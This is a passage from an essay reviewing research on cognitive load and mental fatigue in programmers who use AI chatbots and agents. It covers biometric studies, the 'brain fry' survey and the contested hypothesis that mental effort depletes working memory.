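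The expertise reversal effect occurs when help that benefits novices hinders experts. In Copilot, the help was long, unrequested suggestions. Barke and colleagues found that programmers who already knew what they wanted to write liked suggestions that completed a line, but often lost their train of thought when Copilot offered several lines at once. One participant, who had been programming in Haskell for five years, wondered why they were giving the suggestion any attention. Three participants said they had switched Copilot off before the study because it distracted them. Programmers facing an unfamiliar task, however, were willing to read long suggestions carefully and edit them.

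An expert programmer can still be a novice on a particular piece of code. The Haskell programmer already knew what the next lines should be, so the suggestion repeated or interrupted their plan. An equally experienced developer who has never seen the shop's new checkout is a novice on its cache and should benefit from an explanation of it. The same developer will need less explanation after a few weeks, so an agent could gradually shorten its explanations of code the developer has worked on before. To do this well, the agent would need a way to tell what the developer has understood, since approving an edit is poor evidence of understanding it.

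### Predictions

Applied to debugging with an AI agent, the theory makes several predictions that an experiment could test:

- When a bug has many interacting elements, developers who wrote the code will find the cause with less load than equally experienced developers who didn't. The gap will be small for a simple bug such as a misspelt label.
- Removing an agent's unrelated edits will help developers most on complex bugs, and may make no difference on simple ones.
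- Placing an explanation beside the relevant line will work better than placing it in a separate panel, provided that the code and the explanation are hard to understand separately.
- Developers new to a piece of code will understand more of an agent's work if they can pause its output or see it in stages. Developers who know the code well will benefit less.
- Long explanations will help developers who don't know the code and slow down those who do.
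- Hiding a wrong diagnosis will help people who only have to repair the program, but will make it harder for people to judge the agent.

Researchers would have to measure load as well as success, because a faster repair could also mean that developers found the display clearer or checked less.

None of these predictions implies that load must grow with hours worked. The double discount involves the same six elements at nine in the morning and at five in the afternoon. A developer who has spent the day on the checkout may even have combined some of them into a schema, which would reduce the load. A long session can still add elements, for example if the agent leaves behind abandoned diagnoses and half-finished edits, but then clearing these up should help more than taking a break. Predicting that the same nine elements will be harder to hold in the sixth hour than in the first requires the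 further hypothesis of depletion, that mental effort temporarily reduces working memory capacity itself.

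## What has been measured in people who program with AI

In 2026 two groups of researchers attached sensors to students who were programming with a chatbot. White and colleagues found signs that AI increased cognitive load, while Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, found signs that AI reduced it. Both could be right, and knowing what their instruments record helps explain how.

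### What the instruments record

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate the task's mental and physical demands, the time pressure, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Researchers often average the six answers into one score, but Burelli and colleagues advise against relying on that score because it can hide a change in one answer.

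The tactile detection-response task measures load while people work. A small motor on the shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person responds by pressing a button attached to a finger. Slow or missed responses suggest a higher load, as in the colour-change test used with lessons. The method comes from driving research, where researchers use it to judge how much an in-car system distracts the driver. According to Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, its biggest disadvantage is that responding to the signals also affects how well people drive. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, warns that the results are harder to interpret when the main task is undemanding. People tend to perform badly when a task is too easy as well as when it is too hard, so a bored person may react as slowly as an overloaded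 one.

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, theta waves (four to eight cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, and alpha waves (eight to twelve) tend to weaken further back. Researchers combine the two changes in one number, which should rise with load:

theta/alpha ratio = power of frontal theta waves ÷ power of parietal alpha waves

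(Parietal means towards the top and back of the head.) The ratio is more reliable for some tasks than for others. *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* cites an experiment in which a higher load weakened alpha but not theta while people were memorising material, and changed theta but not alpha in a recognition task. Other studies found no link between load and either rhythm.

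A more serious problem for this subject is that the ratio also responds to tiredness. Holm, Lukander and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating Brain Load from the EEG*, found that it rose when people had more tasks to do at once and the longer they had been awake, even after a normal night's sleep. *An Evaluation of the EEG Alpha-to-Theta and Theta-to-Alpha Band Ratios* likewise notes that researchers have linked theta waves both to demanding tasks and to fatigue and drowsiness. A high ratio late in the day could therefore be due to a hard bug or to tiredness.

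Blinking is the simplest signal of cognitive load. People blink less when they read something demanding, apparently to avoid missing any of it, so frequent blinking suggests a lower load. In physical and listening tasks, people blink more as the load rises. Burelli and colleagues used the rule for reading, which seems reasonable for people looking at code and diagrams on a screen.

Like the rating scales used in teaching experiments, none of these signals shows how close a person is to overload.

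### Reading code with a chatbot

White and colleagues asked 20 computer science students to read six short pieces of Java code, each between about 30 and 70 lines long. The students could use Google's Gemini chatbot for three of the pieces and worked alone on the other three. They had at most four to six minutes to read each piece, depending on its length. The researchers then took the chatbot away and gave the students two to three minutes to answer four multiple-choice questions, with the code still on the screen. Because every student worked both with and without AI, the result doesn't depend on one group being better programmers.

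Students reacted to the vibration 11.2% more slowly with AI, which would be 56 milliseconds for somebody who normally reacts in half a second. They also missed 7% of the vibrations with AI, against 3% without it. Typing a question to the chatbot makes it physically awkward to press the button, so the researchers left out reactions recorded while students were typing. Including them would have raised the slowdown to 13.5%.

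Despite the extra effort, the students didn't understand the code better with AI. They averaged 3.22 correct answers out of four with it and 3.23 without. But they got all four right on about half the pieces of code, so the questions were too easy to reveal much of a benefit. The extra effort might still improve understanding of harder code.

Students had a higher load with the chatbot, but their answers were no worse, which fits the theory's prediction that extraneous load does little harm when the material is easy. Two other results suggest that the extra load came from using the chatbot rather than from the code. The increase was similar for the shortest pieces (8.9%) and the longest (9.5%), and it was no smaller for students with more Java experience. It was 15.2% for the medium-length pieces, but mainly because students without AI reacted unusually quickly to them.

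The students reacted 12.7% more slowly with AI while reading, when they also had the chatbot to manage. They were still 6.9% slower during the quiz on the pieces of code they had read with its help, even though they no longer had the chatbot. White and colleagues think these students had built a weaker mental model of the code and had to work harder to reach the same answers. Roughly a quarter of the students did let the chatbot's explanations largely replace reading the code, and one of them complained of having "missed a lot of vital information" that the code itself would have provided.

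Tiredness could produce the same result. The students took the quiz immediately after a more demanding few minutes, so on the depletion hypothesis they would have started it with slightly less working memory. A break before the quiz would help distinguish the two explanations, because a few minutes' rest might relieve tiredness but would not improve a poor mental model.

### Writing code with a chatbot

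Burelli and colleagues gave 60 students in Bari and Copenhagen two programs to write in Java, with 20 minutes for each. One program had to choose between a phone's Wi-Fi and mobile data connections, and the other had to run a simple online shop. Each student wrote one program with ChatGPT and one without, and the researchers varied the order. They presented the tasks mainly as diagrams, which made it harder to paste the whole problem into the chatbot.

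The researchers compared ten physiological measures and found a difference in two. The theta/alpha ratio was lower with AI over the whole session and in the first task, but not in the second. Participants blinked more often with AI in the second task only. Heart rate variability and skin conductance, which the researchers recorded only in Bari, did not differ. Burelli and colleagues interpret both differences as signs of lower load, which they attribute to the chatbot doing part of the work.

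Whether a student had AI and which task came first explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratio, while differences between individual students explained far more. Those differences could affect the comparison within the first task, because different students did it with and without AI.

The study's estimates also allow another interpretation. The ratio was high among students who did the first task without AI, and about one unit lower in all other cases, including among students who did the second task without AI. Perhaps writing a program from an unfamiliar kind of diagram while wearing an EEG headset is hard the first time someone does it alone, and easier after any practice. This would explain why the benefit of AI seemed to disappear in the second task. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, since the effect of AI did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

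### Why the two studies disagree

The difference between reading and writing probably explains much of the disagreement. White's students had to understand existing code and also read the chatbot's explanation of it, while Burelli's students had to produce code, much of which the chatbot could write for them. Burelli and colleagues cite a study by Tang and colleagues in which programmers who knew that AI had written the code they were checking performed better but had a higher load. So AI may reduce the load of writing code but increase the load of understanding it.

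A developer debugging with an agent usually lets it write the code but still does some of the checking, so White's experiment is the closer comparison. It still isn't very close, because both studies used chatbots rather than coding agents, and no participant in either study had to find an unknown fault. The students in Burelli's study also used GPT-4o mini, a small model well behind what developers use now.

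White and colleagues attribute the higher load to doing two tasks at once. Burelli's students also had a chatbot to manage, but their theta/alpha ratio fell or stayed level when they used AI. Holm and colleagues had found that this ratio rises when people do several tasks at once, so it should have risen if managing the chatbot were a heavy burden. The burden may have been lighter in Burelli's study because the chatbot was beside the code on the same screen, while White's students had to look across at a second monitor. Burelli's students also had more practice. About four-fifths used AI every day, whereas half of White's students rarely or never used language models for coding.

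Disengagement could also explain Burelli's result, since a student who has handed the problem to ChatGPT may be thinking about it less. The EEG can't distinguish this from a reduction in extraneous load, because both would lower the theta/alpha ratio.

In White's experiment, slow reactions seem to indicate more effort. Students reacted more slowly during the timed quiz, which was demanding, than during the reading, with or without AI. Bored people can also react slowly, but the quiz result is evidence against the same explanation here, that the chatbot left the students with too little to do.

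The two instruments may also give conflicting results. The vibration test measures how much attention people have left for something else, while the EEG ratio measures brain activity that usually accompanies effort. A student skimming a long chatbot reply might be slow to notice a vibration even though they aren't thinking very hard about the code. Researchers could settle this by giving the same people both reading and writing tasks, with and without AI, and using both instruments throughout. The evidence doesn't yet support a general claim that AI raises or lowers the load of programming. The effect seems to depend on which part of the work the AI takes over.

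### How well people judge their own effort

White's students rated their workload about the same with AI as without it. Their answers to a single question about how difficult each task had been didn't differ significantly either. White and colleagues conclude that the students didn't notice the extra effort, and suggest that effort is particularly likely to go unnoticed with chatbots because their designers try to make them feel easy to use.

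This may be right, but the comparison favours the vibration test. Each student supplied about 400 reaction times and only six sets of ratings, so a modest difference in the ratings would have been easy to miss. The students also gave their ratings after the quiz, so each rating covered both a few minutes of reading, in some cases with a chatbot, and a few minutes of timed questions without one. The paper's title includes the phrase "feeling easier", but the students did not rate the work with AI as significantly easier.

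Speed is easier to check than effort because researchers can time the work. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its earlier trial, in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. Burelli and colleagues report that these developers expected beforehand that AI would make them 24% faster, and still believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

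The slowdown result is out of date, because the trial used tools from February to June 2025. METR began a new experiment that August but considers the data unreliable, because many more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026. The developers' misjudgement is still informative, because they were experienced and were estimating AI's effect on work they had just done.

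Misjudging speed may be related to misjudging effort. White and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yu and colleagues in which people expected AI to save them time on tasks where it saved none. The suggested explanation is that the work felt less effortful, and people took this to mean it was quicker.

In Burelli's study, however, students who thought they had done well generally had, whether or not they used AI. But their ratings of mental demand had no clear relationship with how well they did. A developer's opinion of their own work may therefore be more useful than their opinion of how hard they had to think.

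### Confusion that lasts

The short laboratory studies measure load but provide very little evidence about fatigue. The evidence of fatigue comes from self-reports, and the researchers who collected them did not measure load. Fatigue among programmers also predates AI agents. Starr and Storey cite an earlier survey by Sarkar and Parnin in which most of 311 developers reported severe and frequent problems with fatigue.

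Starr and Storey's interviews suggest that the tiring part of debugging is being confused for a long time. On their account, an unexpected result holds a developer's attention until the developer can explain it. They base this partly on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's model of attention as a limited resource. One of the 27 developers said that "being in that headspace is quite tiring" and described feeling relieved and ready for a break once the problem was solved. The same developer recalled having no patience left by four o'clock on a Thursday, after a week on one problem. A colleague who wasn't yet sick of the problem calmly helped.

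Confusion can also continue after a developer stops working on a problem. One developer had an idea about a bug while walking to lunch. This may be useful, but it also suggests that stopping work doesn't always end the mental effort. Starr and Storey ask how much an unsolved problem burdens a developer who is trying to concentrate on something else.

Several developers described what Starr and Storey call "blindness effects", in which a tired person looks at code and fails to see what is wrong with it, or reads it as the opposite of what is written. Starr and Storey relate this to laboratory findings that tired people have more trouble focusing on relevant information and ignoring the rest. This is worrying when a developer is checking an agent's work, because one who confidently misreads the code will approve the change instead of stopping, as they might if they felt exhausted.

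Many of the developers recommended breaks, and not only for comfort. One called going out for a coffee a "wizard move" and said it had helped many times. It isn't clear why breaks help. They may restore something that effort had used up, or they may only interrupt an unproductive line of thought.

Some of what the developers said fits cognitive load theory well. Familiar errors confused them less, even before they knew the cause, because they knew where to look. In the theory's terms, they had a schema. But confusion differs from load, because a bug can involve very few elements and still be baffling, such as when a program stops without a message. One developer distinguished between dead ends that ruled something out and dead ends that taught nothing, and found the second kind very difficult. Both could take the same amount of working memory. The difference seems to be whether the developer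 is making progress, which the number of elements doesn't capture.

If lasting confusion is what tires people, an agent could help or harm. A correct and convincing diagnosis would end the confusion early. But agents often change several things at once, and one of the developers, who coaches others, warned against exactly this habit in people. If somebody changes one small thing and the program behaves differently, they know why. If an agent edits five files and the error disappears, the developer has a working program and may be as confused as before. (This extends Starr and Storey's account, which is not specifically about agents.)

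Starr carried out all the interviews and had already written a book on related ideas and suspected a link between troubleshooting and fatigue, which is a reason for caution about the account. Starr and Storey acknowledge this, and they asked open questions about feelings to reduce its influence. They later showed their diagrams to seven of the same developers and revised the diagrams until two developers in a row found them highly recognisable. This is good evidence that the diagrams describe a familiar experience, but much weaker evidence that confusion causes fatigue. Developers probably spend longest on the hardest problems, often under pressure, so the time, difficulty or pressure could explain the fatigue instead.

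### "Brain fry"

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) surveyed a larger group, 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, carried out the survey in January and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March.

A survey asked people whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools too much, "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users said yes. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports a figure of 18% among people in software engineering and development. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slow decisions and headaches.

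The question combines a symptom with the researchers' explanation for it, so anyone who answers yes accepts both. People can tell that they are tired, and may have a fair idea that AI contributed, but they can't observe that they have exceeded their cognitive capacity. The word "ever" also means that one bad afternoon counts as much as a bad month. The 14% is best understood as the share of AI users who recognise the experience. It doesn't show how often the experience happens, or that overload causes it.

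The figures for oversight are more useful, because they compare people doing different kinds of work. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the example that reading and interpreting text written by a language model requires a lot of oversight, while letting an agent complete administrative tasks requires less. Workers whose use of AI needed more oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* adds that direct oversight of agents was the strongest driver of strain in the survey. One senior engineering manager described putting more work into managing the tools than into solving the problem. In cognitive load theory, the effort of managing the tools would count as extraneous load.

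These results are consistent with the idea that checking AI output overloads people and that overload tires them. But people rated both their own oversight and their own fatigue, and someone who is already exhausted may find any amount of checking excessive. People who oversee a lot of AI work may also have harder jobs. Since the researchers surveyed everyone only once, they can't tell whether the oversight came before the fatigue. The Decoder also reports that workers whose employers valued work-life balance had 28% lower fatigue scores. This difference is bigger than the one associated with oversight, so working conditions may matter at least as much as the AI.

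In the survey, people with brain fry reported 39% more major errors and 33% more decision fatigue than others, but nobody checked their work. Self-rated productivity rose from 3.3 out of five among people using one AI tool to 4.1 among those using three, then fell to 3.7 among those using four or more, according to Isarta's *Brain Fry*. The Decoder presents three tools as the limit, but the survey compared different people, so it doesn't establish that adding a fourth tool makes someone less productive. The self-ratings may also be wrong, since developers in METR's trial misjudged their own productivity.

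BCG's researchers distinguish brain fry from burnout. People who used AI to replace repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, so AI might reduce burnout while causing brain fry. Gabriella Kellerman, one of the researchers, told Isarta that brain fry disappears when people take a break. Recovery took longer for at least one person, a finance director who had been going back and forth with AI, could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

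A break relieves both overload and fatigue, because someone who walks away from four agents stops receiving information from them and also rests. Feeling better afterwards is therefore not enough to tell which was the problem. If, on returning, the person can cope with one agent straight away but not with four, they were probably overloaded, whereas if even a single simple task feels too much, they are probably tired.

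### From minutes to hours

White's students spent at most 45 minutes reading code and answering questions across six tasks. The researchers gave them a minute's rest after each task to limit fatigue, and varied the task order so that any remaining tiredness would affect both conditions equally. Burelli and colleagues varied the order for the same reason. This is good practice for comparing load with and without AI, but both experiments were designed to keep fatigue out of the results, so they can't provide much evidence about it.

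Tiredness should raise the theta/alpha ratio, but in Burelli's study the ratio didn't rise between the first task and the second, which hints that the students weren't getting tired. However, each session lasted only about 90 minutes, including the preparation and questionnaires, and the students had a break from coding between the tasks. Practice may also have lowered the ratio by as much as tiredness raised it.

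Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a US technology company with 200 employees, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that AI tools increased people's workload, which led to more burnout. Workload here means the amount of work people took on, not the load on their working memory. An employee can burn out after months of work even if each task is easy.

A debugging session lies between these extremes, and its demands vary. Starr and Storey cite a study by Alaboudi and LaToza of developers who live-streamed their programming, in which the 89 debugging episodes lasted from five seconds to two hours. Someone who says they debugged all afternoon may have had a few minutes of very high load, several long waits for an agent and a lot of routine checking.

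To connect load with fatigue, researchers would have to measure both repeatedly over a working day. They could ask developers to fix bugs with a similar number of interacting elements in the morning, at midday and in the late afternoon, some with an agent and some without, each time recording reaction times, accuracy and how tired the developers felt. If developers reacted more slowly and made more mistakes on equally complex bugs as the day went on, particularly after the hours with the highest load, that would support the claim that load causes fatigue. Boredom or less willingness to try might produce the same results, so the researchers would also need to vary the reward for doing well. The theta/alpha ratio would be a poor measure because it can't separate load from tiredness.

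## Whether mental effort depletes working memory

In its original form, cognitive load theory gives no reason for the double discount to become harder as the day goes on. According to Sweller and colleagues, the theory implicitly assumed that each person's working-memory capacity is roughly constant, and that only what the person has learned makes much difference to it. Overload then depends on one comparison:

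overload occurs when interacting elements > working-memory capacity

Depletion would lower working memory capacity. With a capacity of four, the developer who wrote the checkout code can just hold the bug's four elements. If a day's effort lowers that capacity to three, the developer can no longer hold all four. A bug with one or two elements would be as easy as before, and a newcomer facing six would have been overloaded from the start, so the decline should be clearest on bugs close to a person's limit. Someone who had only lost motivation would probably do worse on simple bugs too.

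### The case for depletion

*Extending Cognitive Load Theory to Incorporate Working Memory Resource Depletion* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) proposed adding to the theory the idea that mental effort depletes working memory capacity and rest restores it. Sweller, who founded the theory, was a co-author.

They knew of very little direct evidence that mental effort depletes working memory, and most of it came from experiments that Brandon Schmeichel published in 2007. Students who had to ignore words on the screen during a silent video of a person talking then did worse on a working-memory test than students who had watched without that instruction. So did students who had to write a story without the letters a and n, and students who had to exaggerate their emotions while watching films. An earlier study had found that similar tasks harmed later reasoning but not the memorising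 of nonsense syllables, which fits a theory that only complex material strains working memory.

Depletion may also be limited to the kind of material that caused it. In 2011 Healey, Hasher and Danilova reported that ignoring words impaired performance on a later memory test with words but not on one with arrows, and that ignoring arrows impaired performance only on the test with arrows. If so, a developer worn out by reading code might still be able to follow a diagram.

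None of these experiments involved learning, so Chen and colleagues turned to the spacing effect. People learn more from studying the same material for the same total time when there are gaps between sessions. Psychologists have known this since the 1880s but disagree about the cause. Chen and colleagues suggested that continuous (massed) practice depletes working memory and that the gaps let it recover.

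### Two experiments in Chengdu

In the first experiment, 85 pupils aged about ten, in two classes at a primary school in Chengdu, China, learned to add fractions with different denominators. The lesson consisted of three worked examples, each followed by a similar problem, and took 15 minutes. The massed class did it all at once, and the spaced class did five minutes a day for three days. Each class then took a 15-minute working-memory test and a test on fractions, the massed class immediately and the spaced class on the fourth day. In the memory test, pupils saw an equation for five seconds, marked it as right or wrong, and tried to remember its first digit. After three to six equations they wrote down all the digits in order.

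The spaced class recalled 78% of the digits, while the massed class recalled 47%. The spaced class also judged more equations correctly (91% against 80%) and scored higher on fractions (75% against 46%). The schedule accounted for 17.5% of the variation in digit memory, 13.8% in equation judgements and 10.8% in fractions scores. The difference in digit memory is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a very large effect for 15 minutes of fractions. A pupil picked at random from the spaced class would recall more digits than one from the massed class roughly three times in four.

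But Chen and colleagues assigned whole classes to the two schedules instead of assigning pupils at random, and they didn't test anyone's memory before the lesson, so pupils in one class may have had better memories from the start. Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski (2019) added a test beforehand, among other precautions, to a related experiment in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions*. Chen and colleagues also had to exclude 31 of the 85 pupils, 18 of the 42 in the spaced class and 13 of the 43 in the massed class, because they had written the digits down instead of remembering them. If pupils with poor memories were the most likely to write the digits down, these exclusions would have raised the spaced class's average more.

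The second experiment dealt with both problems. Two classes of eleven-year-olds, with 82 pupils between them, each learned one algebra topic in a single lesson and another in spaced lessons, in opposite orders. Pupils couldn't write anything until they had seen all the equations, and then had to recall the digits and which equations had been right. Chen and colleagues could analyse only 61 of the pupils, because some had left to train for a mathematics competition and others hadn't filled in their details.

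This time the schedule made no significant difference to digit memory. The two classes swapped schedules after the first week. The massed class recalled more digits than the spaced class in the first week (62% against 51%) and fewer in the second (77% against 86%), so the same pupils scored higher both times. Two classes at one school can evidently differ by about ten points regardless of schedule, although the gap in the first experiment was three times as large.

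The other measures did favour spacing. After spaced lessons, pupils were better at recalling which equations had been right and at algebra. The schedule accounted for about 8% of the variation in recall scores and 6.5% in algebra scores, after allowing for differences between the weeks. Pupils also rated the memory test as easier after spaced lessons, by half a point on a nine-point scale in the first week and by three points in the second.

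Chen and colleagues concluded that the assumption of a fixed capacity "needs to be jettisoned", and Sweller and colleagues agreed a year later. This conclusion seems too strong, because one of the two memory measures in the better experiment showed no effect. A lower score also doesn't have to mean a smaller capacity. The massed pupils took the memory test straight after a lesson, while the spaced pupils took it fresh on another day, so the massed pupils may have been tired of equations and tried less hard to remember more of them.

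Chen and colleagues had a good reason for the delay, because they wanted to know whether capacity recovers after rest. They also point out that the delay gave the spaced pupils longer to forget the mathematics, which should have put those pupils at a disadvantage. That strengthens the evidence that spacing helped pupils learn, but it doesn't distinguish depletion from boredom.

### Spacing without depletion

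Several of the same researchers later tested whether depletion depends on complexity, as the theory implies. *The effect of element interactivity and mental rehearsal on working memory resource depletion* (Chen, Kai Yin Chan and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments with 341 participants. In the first, material with more interacting elements caused more depletion. The other three also tested whether spacing improved learning, as did two experiments in *The role of mental rehearsal and working memory resource depletion in the spacing effect* (Chan, Chen and Paas, 2025).

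| Experiment | Material | Did spacing help? | Was there depletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, second | Simple | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues, third | Complex, for less knowledgeable learners | Yes | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues, fourth | The same, for more knowledgeable learners | No | No |
| Chan and colleagues, first | Simple | Yes | No |
| Chan and colleagues, second | Complex | Yes | No |

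Spacing helped in four of these five experiments, but only one of those four found depletion. Something else must explain most of the benefit, and both papers suggest mental rehearsal, where learners go over the material in their heads during the gap. Rehearsal should be easiest with simple material, which learners can keep in mind without looking at it. It would improve learning without changing scores on a working-memory test, which is the pattern in three of the five experiments.

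The benefit of time away from a bug could come from no longer thinking about it, which lets depleted working memory recover, or from continuing to think about it, which is rehearsal. Starr and Storey's developer who had an idea on the way to lunch fits rehearsal better, although a bug with six interacting elements may be too complicated to rehearse without the code.

Chan and colleagues suggest that their second experiment found no depletion because the learners may have developed schemas that reduced the load of the complex material, so it no longer required enough effort to deplete working memory. This fits the theory and the contrast between less and more knowledgeable learners in the 2024 experiments. But de Jong objected to this kind of explanation. If researchers call the material complex when they find depletion, and credit the learners with schemas when they don't, no result can count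 against the hypothesis. To avoid this, they would have to measure what learners know beforehand and predict which of them will show depletion.

*On rest-from-deliberate practice as a mechanism for the spacing effect*, a commentary by Sana, Yan and Carvalho on a later version of the depletion argument, raises a broader objection. They note that many classic experiments filled the gap between two presentations of a word with other words to learn, so people had no rest, yet spacing still helped. In one experiment from 1970, it helped more when the task in the gap was harder. Gaps of a week can also work better than gaps of a day, and gaps of months better than gaps of weeks. It's hard to see how recovery could explain this, since working memory presumably doesn't take a month to recover from a vocabulary lesson.

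Sana and colleagues add that working memory recovers within 10 to 15 seconds, citing the Petersons' experiments with three consonants. This part of their argument is weaker because the Petersons measured how quickly people forget letters they can't rehearse, not how quickly capacity returns after hard work.

Researchers have other explanations for the spacing effect. A gap lets people forget a little, and the extra effort of recalling the material next time may strengthen the memory. Rest may also give the brain time to stabilise what it has just taken in. *Should we all just take 10?*, a meta-analysis of short rests after learning, cites a study in which the benefit was absent immediately after the rest but appeared seven days later. If rest worked by restoring working memory capacity, the benefit should have appeared immediately.

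All this counts against depletion as the usual cause of the spacing effect, but effort could still reduce working memory even if spacing works for other reasons. The evidence from other kinds of lesson is mixed. *Cognitive load theory, resource depletion and the delayed testing effect* reports that students who had to piece together a puzzle poem were more depleted immediately afterwards than after a delay. But *Retrieval Practice Enhances New Learning but does Not Affect Performance in Subsequent Arithmetic Tasks* found that practising recall did not affect people's later arithmetic, even on an unfamiliar kind that should need a lot of working memory.

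### Ego depletion

The idea that effort uses up a mental resource is better known from research on self-control. In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that resisting an impulse draws on a limited supply, leaving people with less self-control afterwards. Psychologists call this ego depletion. In a typical experiment, one group does a task that requires self-control, another does an easier version, and then both do the same second task. Researchers report the difference in second-task performance as Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A 2010 review of 198 experiments found an average d of 0.62, which would mean that someone from the easier condition outperforms someone from the harder one about 67 times in 100.

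Many of those experiments were small, with about 27 people in each group on average, and journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Hagger and colleagues therefore had 23 laboratories run the same procedure, with 2,141 people in total. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an effect size (d) of 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Critics replied that the tasks were not typical of ego-depletion research.

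Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, answered that criticism by asking specialists to choose the tasks. Schmeichel, one of the project's leaders, had run earlier experiments that Chen and colleagues relied on. Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. An effect that size means someone from the easier condition does better than someone from the harder condition about 52 times in 100. The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under the moderate effect, around 0.30, that the researchers had specified in advance. They had excluded 30% of participants under rules also set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08.

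*A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) reports a slightly larger effect across twelve laboratories. The 1,775 participants first did a Stroop task, which involves naming the colour a word is printed in while ignoring the different colour it spells. The effect on a later test of controlling eye movements was 0.10, or 0.16 after the researchers removed people who might have answered at random. Ego depletion may exist, but it appears to be much smaller than psychologists once believed.

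### How much this says about working memory

Sweller and colleagues reply that many studies of ego depletion have little to do with working memory. Refusing sweets on a diet, for example, is unlikely to affect it in the same way as learning mathematics. That example is fair, and most of the tasks in the large replications didn't measure working memory. But Chen and colleagues had called Schmeichel's self-control experiments "convincing evidence" of depletion. Supporters of the extension can't cite those experiments and then dismiss similar ones that found no depletion as irrelevant.

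Some of the failures involve the same tasks. In 16 of the laboratories in Vohs and colleagues' project, people wrote a story for five minutes, half of them without the letters a and n. That half found that writing took far more effort. Both groups then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon, which require reasoning because few people know the answer. The effect on their answers was 0.01. These questions don't test working-memory capacity, so the result doesn't directly contradict Schmeichel's.

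Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues (2016), in *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences*, showed 200 students a six-minute video that earlier researchers had used, and told half of them to ignore the words on the screen. All the students then checked equations while remembering words, a test much like the one in Chengdu. Those told to ignore the on-screen words did no worse than the others. With 100 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations or more, but could easily have missed a small one.

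*Ego Depletion Does Not Interfere With Working Memory Performance* (Singh and Göritz, 2018) analysed data from 1,385 adults who took part online, a larger sample that made a small effect easier to detect. Participants crossed out the letter e or did a Stroop task, in easy or demanding versions, and then sorted jumbled letters and numbers in their heads. The demanding versions had no effect on their sorting, even though the researchers scored it in several ways to make an effect easier to find. Singh and Göritz also cite a meta-analysis in which ego depletion seemed to impair working memory until the analysts corrected for small studies and unpublished null results.

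Some evidence does support depletion. *Ego Depletion in Real-Time* found that people whose performance declined during a letter-crossing task also did worse on a working-memory task afterwards, while people whose performance held up did not. But loss of interest could also explain this result, since someone who gets bored of crossing out letters is likely to bring the same lack of interest to the next task.

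The self-control experiments thus weaken the case that any kind of effort depletes working memory. They are less relevant to the narrower claim that learning complex material depletes it, because crossing out letters is tedious but doesn't require people to relate many new pieces of information. Only the classroom experiments test that claim directly, and their results conflict.

### From a school lesson to a day of debugging

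The Chengdu pupils worked for 15 minutes, so applying the result to a developer's sixth hour is a large extrapolation. If recall fell from 78% to 47% in 15 minutes and kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero within 40 minutes. Either the first experiment overstated the effect, or depletion soon levels off, or people recover quickly. Chen and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that they didn't know how much effort causes depletion or how fast rest reverses it. Without those two figures, the hypothesis can't predict when a developer's working memory will decline, or whether it will decline at all.

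A debugging session also contains many pauses. A developer who waits ten minutes for an agent might recover some working memory capacity, but only if the wait counts as rest. Chen and colleagues left open whether people need complete rest or only a change of activity. Sana and colleagues complain that later work treated studying a text as rest if it was unrelated to the material being tested. By that definition, a developer who reviews a second agent's work while the first is running could be resting, though few developers would agree.

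Experience should protect developers to some extent. If depletion affects only people for whom the material is complex, a payments specialist could work on familiar code all day without losing capacity, but would be more likely to lose it when reading unfamiliar code written by an agent. This could plausibly explain why supervising agents might be unusually tiring, but it relies on an uncertain effect in children and an untested assumption about adults.

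The negative results also don't show that long debugging sessions leave working memory intact. The first tasks in the large replications took minutes, and a person might cope with ten minutes of self-control but still decline over a working day. Professional developers have stronger reasons than volunteers to keep trying, and may be able to hide a decline by working harder.

Depletion is so far a possible but weakly supported explanation of developers' fatigue, and a developer's exhaustion is not itself evidence for it. In Vohs and colleagues' project, the harder tasks left people feeling more tired (d = 0.24), but their later performance hardly changed. The clearest difference was in how soon they gave up. In the laboratories that used letter-crossing, people who had done the harder version spent slightly less time on puzzles, some of them impossible, before ringing a bell to stop (d = 0.15).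 A developer who feels drained at the end of the day may likewise have as much working memory as in the morning but be less willing to use it, perhaps because effort has come to seem less worthwhile or because the brain's chemistry has changed.

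## Other explanations of mental fatigue

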